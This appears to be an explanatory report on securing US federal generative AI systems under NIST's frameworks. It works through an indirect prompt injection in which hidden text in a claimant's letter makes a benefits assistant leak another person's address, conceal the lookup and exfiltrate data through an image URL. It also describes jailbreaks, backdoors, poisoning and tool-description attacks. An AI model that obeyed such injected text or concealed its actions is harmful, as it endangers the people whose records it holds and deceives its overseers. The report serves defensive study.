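# Security controls for generative AI and AI-enabled threats in government systems

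## How government systems are secured and what generative AI changes

Security controls are the safeguards an organisation builds into its computer systems and the work around them, such as access limits, encryption, activity logs, backups, staff training and checks on suppliers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) defines them as countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, or that manage privacy risks. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter it improperly, and availability means that it is there when people need it.

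Government agencies have long had to apply security controls to protect the tax returns, medical histories and police files they hold. Since about 2023, many have also begun to run generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, and attackers have begun to use it too. Standards writers designed most of the existing controls for software that does the same thing each time it runs, which generative AI often does not do.

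In the United States, five bodies share most of the work. NIST writes the technical standards and the catalogue of controls. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets the policy that agencies must follow for their systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies defend their networks and can order them to fix particular weaknesses. Inspectors general, who are independent watchdogs, evaluate security within their own agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, but it depends on what they hand over. In a 2026 review of six agencies, GAO could not establish how much access the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had to their systems or whether the team followed security rules, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO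 says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### How far agencies have adopted generative AI

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) gives the clearest count of generative AI uses alone. Across 11 agencies, reported generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. All reported AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period, so the generative share grew from about 6% to about 25%.

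Newer figures count all types of AI together. OMB's yearly inventory lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025, 105% more than in 2024 according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%. The percentages differ because Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757, while the Brookings percentage implies a total of about 2,130.

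Some of the growth in the federal AI inventory comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, a jump its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it includes projects that agencies have only planned or have already retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses, about half the total, as deployed or in pilot.

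Access to chatbots is a better sign of how widely generative AI has spread. An OMB official, Eric Ueland, told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, FedScoop reported. That implies access for at least 180,000 people, though not how many use it or for what. Microsoft's Copilot alone accounts for 102 inventory entries. The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs also runs interview transcripts and other inspection data through Copilot Chat, according to Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*.

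### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives SI the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A federal "SI system" may therefore be a simple program that flags suspicious invoices, whereas AI companies generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

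Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stand for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. Meanwhile, both "AI" and "super intelligence" are in use. NIST announced on 20 October, in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, that it had renamed its control overlays project but had not altered earlier publications. GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch, still wrote "AI" in November, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using that term. Anyone searching for federal guidance therefore needs both terms. The abbreviation "SI" is ambiguous because NIST's control catalogue already uses it as the prefix for the System and Information Integrity family of controls.

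### How an agency secures an ordinary system

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the seven-step procedure that federal agencies follow: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. This section illustrates the steps with an invented agency that pays disability benefits and keeps its claimants' records in a case-file database.

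To prepare, the agency names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then categorises the database. For each kind of information in it, staff rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. The highest rating counts, under the "high-water mark" rule that *Step 1 Identify Risks and Define Protection Requirements* summarises. Suppose that office contact details rate low on everything, medical reports rate moderate for confidentiality and payment records rate moderate for integrity. The database holds all of them, so it rates moderate on both properties. A day's outage might do little harm, which makes availability low, but the system as a whole takes the highest of its three ratings and is therefore moderate-impact.

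That rating determines where the agency starts in NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53. The catalogue has 1,014 active controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control) in 20 families, according to FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. Many entries have blanks for the agency to fill. For example, one control limits failed login attempts, and the agency chooses how many to allow and over what period. Nobody applies the whole catalogue. A companion volume, SP 800-53B (NIST, 2020), sets out three baselines, which are the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

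The benefits agency tailors the moderate baseline. It drops controls that don't apply (rules for wireless networks, say, where there is no wireless network), sets the values that the controls leave open, adds controls for risks that the baseline misses, and writes down its reasons. Adding controls matters because the baselines change less often than the catalogue. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* records an August 2025 release that added three controls and enhancements but did not change the baselines. One of the three, as NIST describes it, recommends designing systems to withstand an attack and recover from it while their critical functions keep running. An agency that uses its baseline unchanged will not have that control.

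When many systems share unusual features, one organization can tailor the controls once for all of them and publish the result as an overlay. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. NIST is drafting several overlays for AI.

Once the agency has put its controls in place, assessors read the documentation, interview staff and run tests to determine whether the controls are, in NIST's words, "in place, operating as intended, and producing the desired results". An agency can inherit some controls from another organisation. For example, a database on a commercial cloud is protected by the cloud company's locks on the data centre's doors. FedRAMP, the federal programme behind the count above, is meant to let many agencies use the same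 assessment of a cloud service. According to NIST, the framework assigns responsibility for inherited controls as well as for the agency's own.

A senior official then reads the findings, along with a list of unresolved weaknesses and dates for fixing them, and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authorisation to operate. This records that a named person knew of the risk and accepted it, but does not certify that the system is safe. The agency then monitors the system and reviews it again after any significant change, such as a new component with access to the records.

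### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is to follow a given text. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then on examples of requests and good responses, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer.

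It matters for security that a language model receives its input as one sequence. When someone asks an agency chatbot a question, the software joins the developers' standing instructions, the question and any documents the answer may need into a single stream of text, with special markers showing where each part begins. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developers' instructions and to treat documents as information rather than instructions, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this. Language models have no equivalent of the separate channels in database software, where a well-written program sends the command through one channel and the claimant's name through another, so that the name can never run as a command, whatever characters it contains.

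GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) classes generative AI as nondeterministic, meaning identical inputs may produce different outputs. One cause is that the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probability. Small changes in the input's wording can also change the output.

This makes the assessor's job harder. One test can largely settle whether an account locks after five failed log-ins, but testing a model yields an error rate. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a mistake are therefore consistent with an error rate of almost 1%, or nearly 100 mishandled letters a month in an office that receives 10,000. Even this limit assumes that the test letters resemble the real ones, and an attacker can write one unlike any in the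 test.

A model on its own produces only text. An AI agent is a model with tools attached, and GAO describes agents as systems that can carry out complex tasks autonomously and make decisions as conditions change. The software includes in the model's input a list of the available tools, such as a file search or an email program, and the format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, ordinary code runs the tool, which may open a file or send a message, and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another request, until it produces a final answer. How much the agent can access depends on the account under which the tool runs.

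### The example: an assistant for benefits caseworkers

Suppose the benefits agency adds an AI assistant to its case-file database. Claimants write in about missed payments, changes of address, new diagnoses and appeals. The mailroom scans paper letters, claimants upload digital ones through a website, and software converts them all to plain text. The assistant summarises each letter for a caseworker, looks up the claimant's file and drafts a reply.

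The system has four main parts. The first is a commercial language model that runs on a cloud company's servers. The second is the standing instructions, in which the agency's developers specify what the model should look for in a letter and what a reply should contain. The third is a search tool that queries the case-file database through its own account. That account can open every file in the office because any caseworker may receive any letter. The fourth is a drafting tool that saves the reply in a folder attached to the case, where the caseworker reads, corrects and sends it. The caseworker still makes the decisions about benefits.

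The files contain names, addresses, Social Security numbers, bank details, household income, medical reports and caseworkers' notes, and the letters contain whatever their writers chose to include.

Real agencies have similar projects. According to Brookings, 17 of the AI uses that the Social Security Administration reported for 2025, or about half, support public services and benefits processing. The assistant works with the same records as the database, so for security purposes it is at least a moderate-impact system. This rating is easy to confuse with OMB's separate "high-impact" label, which applies when an AI's output serves as the principal basis for a decision or action. High-impact uses must meet minimum standards of risk management. An agency could argue that an assistant that only drafts letters falls outside the label. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told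 FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". The security rating of the records stays the same whether or not the label applies.

### Three separate problems

The subject of AI and government security covers three problems with different causes and mostly different remedies, though people often discuss them as one.

One threat is an attack on an agency's own AI. An outsider tries to make an assistant, chatbot or coding tool do something the agency did not intend, through the text it takes in, the tools it can call or the components suppliers provide.

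Generative AI can also cause harm through ordinary use, without an attacker. An employee might paste a claimant's medical history into a chatbot that the agency never approved, or a busy caseworker might pass on a model's incorrect description of a rule. Much of the remedy for these problems is contracts, data rules and training.

Finally, attackers use AI themselves, and they may target agencies that have none. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. An agency that banned generative AI would end the attacks on its own models and prevent many of the leaks, but it would remain just as exposed to that attacker.

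## Attacks on an agency's AI systems

A member of the public can try to influence an agency's AI by typing into a chatbot or sending a letter that an AI assistant will read. A criminal group can publish a web page that ends up in a model's training data, or a software tool that an agency installs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts such attacks into classes and gives them standard names. It is the 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, which is voluntary for agencies.

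On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents, or "Agentic SI Systems" in the new federal vocabulary, and has a separate index of attacks on them. The 2025 edition has indexes only for predictive and generative AI, and its two paragraphs on agents describe research on their security as still in its early stages. NIST had signalled its interest in January, when a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited research by NIST staff on "agent hijacking", another name for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The new focus suits agencies because an attack on an agent can cause it to open a file or send a message, whereas an attack on a plain chatbot usually just produces bad text. NIST may still revise the draft, so the descriptions of attack classes below follow the 2025 edition.

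Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and the access the attack requires. Attackers may try to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or obtain private information, the same three harms that ordinary security guards against. The fourth goal is misuse, getting a model to produce something its owner has forbidden. Some attackers have only enough access to send the model questions, while others can change a document it will read, insert examples into its training data, or alter its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

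### Direct prompt injection

In a direct attack, the attacker is a user who writes a message that leads the model to disregard its developers' standing instructions. Anyone who can open an agency's public chatbot has the access needed. An attack meant to produce forbidden output is called a jailbreak.

Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that hand-written jailbreaks exploit. Developers train a model both to follow users' instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that the model follows it instead of refusing, for instance by giving the model a role to play. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English may understand and answer it in a rare language or an unusual encoding. Attackers can automate the search for such wordings by having one model write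 attempts and another judge the results. They can also spread a request over several harmless-looking messages.

The harm depends on what the chatbot can reach. If it only answers questions about office hours, a successful attacker may embarrass the agency or learn the chatbot's standing instructions. If it can query a database, the attacker may extract records or trigger actions the developers never intended. Only caseworkers use the benefits assistant, so a direct attacker would have to be an employee or have an employee's login. That person could probably open the case files anyway.

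### Indirect prompt injection: a letter to the benefits office

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without a login. The attacker places instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will process while doing a task for someone else, who is often the victim. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream.

Injected text can serve any of the goals in the taxonomy. It can make the model waste time on a long task, stop using its search tool, or produce a false summary. It can also make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that spreads by instructing a model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

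Suppose a man wants to find his former wife, who receives disability benefits and has moved to get away from him. He is also a claimant, and he writes to the benefits agency about a missed payment. In white text at the bottom of the page, he instructs the agency's AI assistant to look up her file, put her address in the reply and leave all this out of its summary.

1. He uploads the letter through the agency's website, and software converts it to plain text. The white lines now look like any others. The agency could catch the attack here by checking for text that a person looking at the page would not see, though he could also have written the instructions in ordinary black type.
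2. The assistant's software joins the letter to the standing instructions, and the model processes them together. If the model treats the added lines as part of what the man wrote, and not as an order, the attack fails. Most published tests measure this point.
3. The model requests the former wife's file. The search tool opens it, because its account can open every file in the office. A tool that could open only the letter-writer's own file would return nothing.
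4. The model's input now contains her record, and the model writes a polite reply about the missed payment. Under "the address we hold for you" it puts her address. Before the drafting tool saves the reply, the agency could compare its personal details with those in the man's file.
5. A caseworker reads an accurate summary of the visible letter and a draft that looks routine. She can still stop the leak, but only if she checks the address against the file.
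6. She sends the reply. The agency can't take the address back, but a record of the files the assistant opened could reveal the leak in time to warn the woman.

Another version of the attack would bypass the caseworker. If her screen loads images from the internet automatically, the injected lines could make the model add an image to the draft with the stolen address in the image's URL. The screen would then send the stolen address to the attacker's server as soon as she opened the draft. Vassilev and colleagues list image display among the features that attackers may exploit in this way. The remaining defense is to block the screen from contacting unknown servers.

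The man could also have attacked the integrity of his own case. Instructions hidden in a medical report might lead the model to summarise a minor injury as a permanent disability. The caseworker might then approve a payment based on the false summary, even though no file had leaked.

### Poisoned training data and poisoned documents

An attacker poisons training data by getting material into the collection a developer uses to train a model. Developers gather text from an enormous number of websites, which makes this easier. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Attackers can also target later stages of training, for which developers may collect examples and ratings from many people.

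An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. The phrase might switch off the model's refusals or make it summarise a certain subject wrongly. A poisoned coding assistant might suggest insecure code. The attacker may need to control only a small part of the training data. An agency that buys access to a commercial model can do little to check for such tampering, since few developers publish key details of their data sources.

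Poisoning retrieved documents takes less effort. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker only has to get one document into the collection that the search will return for a chosen question and whose instructions the model will follow. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single document was enough. The benefits office's case files are such a collection. If staff store the man's letter in his file, its hidden lines will enter the model's input again whenever the assistant searches that file, perhaps months later and for another caseworker.

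### Extracting data and models

Extraction attacks usually require only the ability to query a model. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and an attacker who supplies the beginning of a passage may get the rest, including names and phone numbers. Models tend to reveal more when the attacker already knows more. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models disclosed email addresses at rates above 8%, though a model may attach an address to the wrong person.

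This matters most to an agency that trains a model on its own records. The benefits agency has not done so, and its model receives a case file only when the search tool opens it in the database. However, information in the model's input is easier to extract than its training data. Researchers used a small set of fixed questions to recover more than 60% of standing instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset. An attacker can use the same techniques to obtain the full text of a document that the model was only supposed to summarise.

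Attackers can also extract information about the model itself. Researchers have worked out parts of the internal structure of commercial models using only the models' answers. This kind of extraction harms the company that owns the model more than the agency that rents it.

### Tampered components

Agencies build AI systems from models, code libraries and tools made by others, and an attacker who controls one of these parts has access to every system that includes it. For example, the attacker might publish a free model with a backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, experiments have shown that such backdoors can survive both further training by the adopting organisation and additional safety training.

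Attackers can also use tools, because each tool's description is part of the model's input. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how the researchers offered a harmless-looking tool that supplied a random fact each day. After a user installed it, they changed its description to include instructions about a different tool, which sent WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's message history to a number the researchers controlled. Approval prompts gave no protection because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool. An agency that reviews a tool only at installation is vulnerable to the same attack if the supplier can change the description later.

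Agents can also load "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular job. In a preliminary experiment, *SkillsMetric* (2026) ran malicious skills in an isolated environment that contained a fake password as bait. An agent based on Claude leaked it in 1 of 150 runs (0.7%), and one based on Gemini in 12 of 236 (5.1%). The tests were not matched across the two models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

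### Misuse of an agent's tools

An injected instruction, a backdoor or a tampered component does more damage when the model can use tools. The attacker may be able to run programs, delete records or send data out of the agency, depending on which account the tool runs under.

Each action in an attack may look legitimate on its own. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. An administrator might have good reason to do any of these things, but together they are a ransomware attack. The leak from the benefits office also takes two permitted actions, a file search and a saved draft. Someone who reviewed each tool separately could easily approve both.

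### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from under 1% to about 90%. Much of the difference comes from the model's age and the attacker's effort.

Early tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed that hijacking attacks succeed more often when attackers put in more effort. According to NIST, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but the success rate rose sharply once testers developed new attacks for that model. The software company Weights & Biases reports that repeating the attacks raised the average success rate in these tests from 57% to 80%. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try.

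The security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest sponsored by several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email for anything urgent, and contestants could insert text in one place. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final answer. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, as the benefits assistant does, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

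Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. Contestants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, and successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as attempts went on. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts at a 0.5% success rate, or after eight at 8.5%.

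These calculations don't give the odds that a real letter would succeed. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a claimant writing to the benefits office would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not test attacks that develop over several turns. But the rates include contestants' early experiments, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average contestant.

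An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it against another. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on other models, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers may therefore not need to experiment on an agency's own system, where staff might notice them.

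The choice of model makes a large difference to security, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contest results did not consistently follow capability. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. Testers more easily tricked the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

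*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injection attacks on compliance documents that models generate. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, 55.8% against OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 10.7% against the newer Claude Sonnet 5. Success also varied by kind of attack. Attempts to make Sonnet 5 leak information succeeded only 2% of the time. Attempts to make GPT-4o falsify content succeeded in every trial, although simpler attempts to override its instructions succeeded in only 30%. For a benefits agency, this suggests that a model's resistance to leaking a file is weak evidence of whether a letter could corrupt the model's summary. The test documents were synthetic, but real ones may be more complicated.

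Newer models do much better against old attacks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from the Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a new bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

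To find out whether the problem was nearly solved, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the human contestants with teams of AI agents. The agents proposed attack wordings, received a score for each and shared notes on what had worked. The 100 test scenarios used harmless goals. In one, a user booked a tutoring session, and the injected text had to make the target agent record health measurements instead. The researchers chose such goals to test whether a model would follow a stranger's instructions at all, since it might refuse an obviously harmful request even if it would follow other injected instructions.

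The attacking agents could still reliably trick models that had seemed robust in earlier tests, and more capable attacking models had more success against every target. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, three recent models that anyone can download, resisted poorly despite high scores on general tests. The experiment favoured the attackers because the researchers switched off the separate protections that Google normally places around Gemini, and because the attacking agents received detailed feedback that an agency's assistant would not give. Even so, a system's resistance to last year's attacks is weak evidence that it will resist newer ones.

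### Attacks outside the laboratory

Some people already hide instructions in documents to influence AI systems. Kurakin and colleagues mention authors who insert text into their research papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. A dishonest claimant might try something similar with a medical report. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. That figure counts flagged attempts, so it doesn't show how many succeeded.

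Researchers have also attacked real products to demonstrate weaknesses, as Invariant Labs did with WhatsApp. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of such demonstrations since 2024. None of the cases described here involved a government agency's assistant, so the leak from the benefits office is an extrapolation from tests and from attacks on commercial products.

For several other threats, Vassilev and colleagues cite only experiments or theory. Their examples of injections that disable a system's functions are proofs of concept. The evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from experiments, and a backdoor that no test could detect is so far theoretical. The lack of known cases is less reassuring for backdoors than for injections, because a good backdoor is unnoticeable until someone uses it. A disabled assistant would soon draw complaints, and an injected letter leaves text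 that an investigator can find.

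## How threats are turned into a list of required controls

Even if the benefits agency knows that a letter can carry hidden instructions, it still has to work out which of the 1,014 entries in NIST's catalogue to apply and how to fill in their blanks. NIST has two unfinished projects meant to help. The Cyber AI Profile, which came first, describes the results that a whole security programme should achieve. The control overlays are more specific and will list controls for several kinds of AI system. According to MeriTalk, Katerina Megas of NIST said that people at a workshop on the Profile had also asked for guidance on individual controls.

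### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST (2025) published a concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025. It proposed five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes in more detail:

- generative AI that works as an assistant
- predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, for instance to review job applications or decide on credit
- a single AI agent
- several AI agents working together
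- controls for the developers of AI models

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, set out a four-step method. It starts with a use case specific enough to show what the system contains. Their example for generative AI is an assistant that an organisation's staff use to summarise documents and analyse data. The model may run on the organisation's computers or a supplier's, and the assistant may search internal files, the web or both. The benefits assistant is close to the version that runs on a supplier's computers and searches internal files, except that some of its files are letters from the public.

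The next step is a risk assessment. NIST lists the components that need protection, such as training data and the model's parameters and configuration settings, and then the threats to them. Pillitteri and Vassilev name 13 threats to the generative assistant, including indirect prompt injection, data extraction and the compromise of connected resources. Risk assessments give more weight to threats that are likely or would do great harm.

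NIST then selects controls for each risk. For model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model, Pillitteri and Vassilev give 11 controls as examples. Least privilege limits who can alter the model, integrity checks can reveal alterations, and supply-chain controls address models that were already corrupted when acquired. NIST tailors the controls much as an agency would and can add guidance on implementing them.

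Finally, the organisation compares the list with the controls it already has. An existing control may not cover the AI. For example, an agency might check its servers' software for tampering every night but never check the model file. The benefits agency rents its model, so it would find that the cloud company is responsible for most of the controls against model poisoning. NIST has published little on this step, and the slides from its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) mark it "TBD".

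### The draft adjustments for predictive AI

The most detailed example so far is NIST's (2026) annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, released in January. It covers software that predicts when equipment will fail and software that screens job applicants' CVs. Like the benefits assistant, the CV screener processes documents written by strangers.

To draft the outline, NIST matched the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, marked the controls that the moderate baseline already includes, and adapted controls to the use case. The outline has 11 adapted controls and names 48 more candidates. Each control has a code, in which the letters stand for its family and a number in brackets marks an enhancement. Some of the adjustments are:

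- Least privilege (AC-06) applies to software as well as people. Organisations consider giving each AI service its own identity and restricting its account "to only specific datasets, model artifacts and compute resources".
- For vulnerability scanning (RA-05), the catalogue leaves the timing blank. NIST fills it in with "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk.
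- Impact analysis (CM-04), the review of what a change might break, extends to the data and the model's behaviour, because "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior".
- Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) includes tests of whether an attacker can feed the model data that makes it reveal more of its training data.
- Detecting unauthorised commands (SI-03(08)) means checking incoming data for system commands, as organisations already do for attacks on databases.

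The last of these adjustments would work poorly for generative AI. A filter can look for a database command's fixed grammar, but the instruction in the man's letter to the benefits office was in plain English, and an honest claimant might also write "please send me the address".

Five of the 11 adapted controls are already in the moderate baseline. NIST adds discussion to all 11 and fills in a blank in one, RA-05, but does not change the required wording of any. In SP 800-53, the discussion explains a control but is not binding. An agency that already meets the moderate baseline would therefore get six more controls and a lot of advice, but few stricter requirements.

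NIST also assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, though it has promised to revisit this assumption. A public chatbot that only answers questions about office hours might rate as low-impact, and the low baseline lacks least privilege, information flow enforcement and input validation, which are all very important against prompt injection. An agency adding the overlay to a low-impact system would have to check for such omissions itself.

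### What NIST has published and what agencies use meanwhile

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of interagency reports:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, single and multiple |

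The series is behind schedule. In 2025 NIST aimed to issue a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. The January outline moved the date for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. On 2 December 2026 NIST's project page still showed the January outline as its latest document and listed no draft of the generative AI overlay. NIST planned to finish every volume in 2027 if it had the resources.

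Until then, existing requirements remain in force for federal agencies, as *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) notes. An agency with a generative assistant starts from its ordinary baseline and tailors the controls itself. It can copy the format of the January outline, and its assessors can keep using NIST's existing assessment procedures. Because each agency does its own tailoring, two agencies with nearly identical assistants may end up with different controls. The finished overlays may not prevent this, because NIST does not require anyone to use them.

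### The Cyber AI Profile

The Profile, IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An outcome is a result, such as understanding one's legal obligations, and a control is a specific safeguard that helps achieve it.

Megas and colleagues go through the outcomes for three "focus areas". Secure is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, Defend is about using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI. In each area an outcome has a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Organisations should usually address outcomes with priority 1 first. Four outcomes from the govern function show how the ranking works:

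| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and manage legal, regulatory and contractual requirements (GV.OC-03) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Understand and communicate the services that outsiders depend on (GV.OC-04) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Understand and communicate the services that the organisation itself depends on (GV.OC-05) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Set, communicate and maintain statements of risk appetite and tolerance (GV.RM-02) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

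For the benefits agency, GV.OC-04 would mean telling caseworkers what the assistant is for, what mistakes it makes and how to handle them. GV.OC-05 would mean knowing which work would stop if the model became unavailable. Legal requirements rank highest under Defend partly because AI security tools process logs that may contain personal data. Risk tolerance ranks highest under Thwart because new AI-enabled attacks may make the existing tolerance outdated.

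These outcomes are too general to show that the agency's search tool can open too many files. The Profile therefore links each outcome to entries in the control catalogue. For example, it links GV.OC-04 to RA-09, an analysis of which parts of a system are most critical. The agency still has to decide how to apply the control.

NIST may remove the priority rankings. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session on 28 April, presents removal as the preferred option. Megas and colleagues call setting the rankings "a subjective exercise", and NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Some commenters wanted clearer definitions or another level, and others asked why the same outcome ranked differently in different focus areas.

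NIST argues that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that any ranking would soon be out of date, and that organisations may already follow another profile with a conflicting ranking. A low rank could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs, though a high rank could help the team. Security chiefs had told NIST earlier that they were already very busy and could benefit from prioritisation. Without the rankings, each agency would have to decide for itself which of the 106 outcomes to address first.

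The December 2025 text was still the current draft when NIST held further sessions in May 2026, including one on agents. Executive Gov reported that NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026.

### A worked example: eight controls for the benefits assistant

The selection below is an illustration, not a NIST overlay. It assumes the benefits agency has already applied the moderate baseline to its case-file database and must now decide what to change because of the assistant. Seven of the controls are in that baseline, and the agency adds output filtering (SI-15), which is not. The second column paraphrases the catalogue.

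| Control | Ordinary requirement | Setting for the assistant | Evidence for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-03) | The system permits only approved access. | Code outside the model lets the search tool open only the letter-writer's file. | Test requests for other people's files, all refused |
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Users and programs get only the access their tasks need. | The tool's account cannot read bank details or change records. | The account's permissions, compared with a written list of its tasks |
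| Information flow enforcement (AC-04) | Information moves only along approved routes. | Drafts go only to the case folder, and the caseworker's screen loads no outside images. | Network rules, and a test draft whose image link fails to load |
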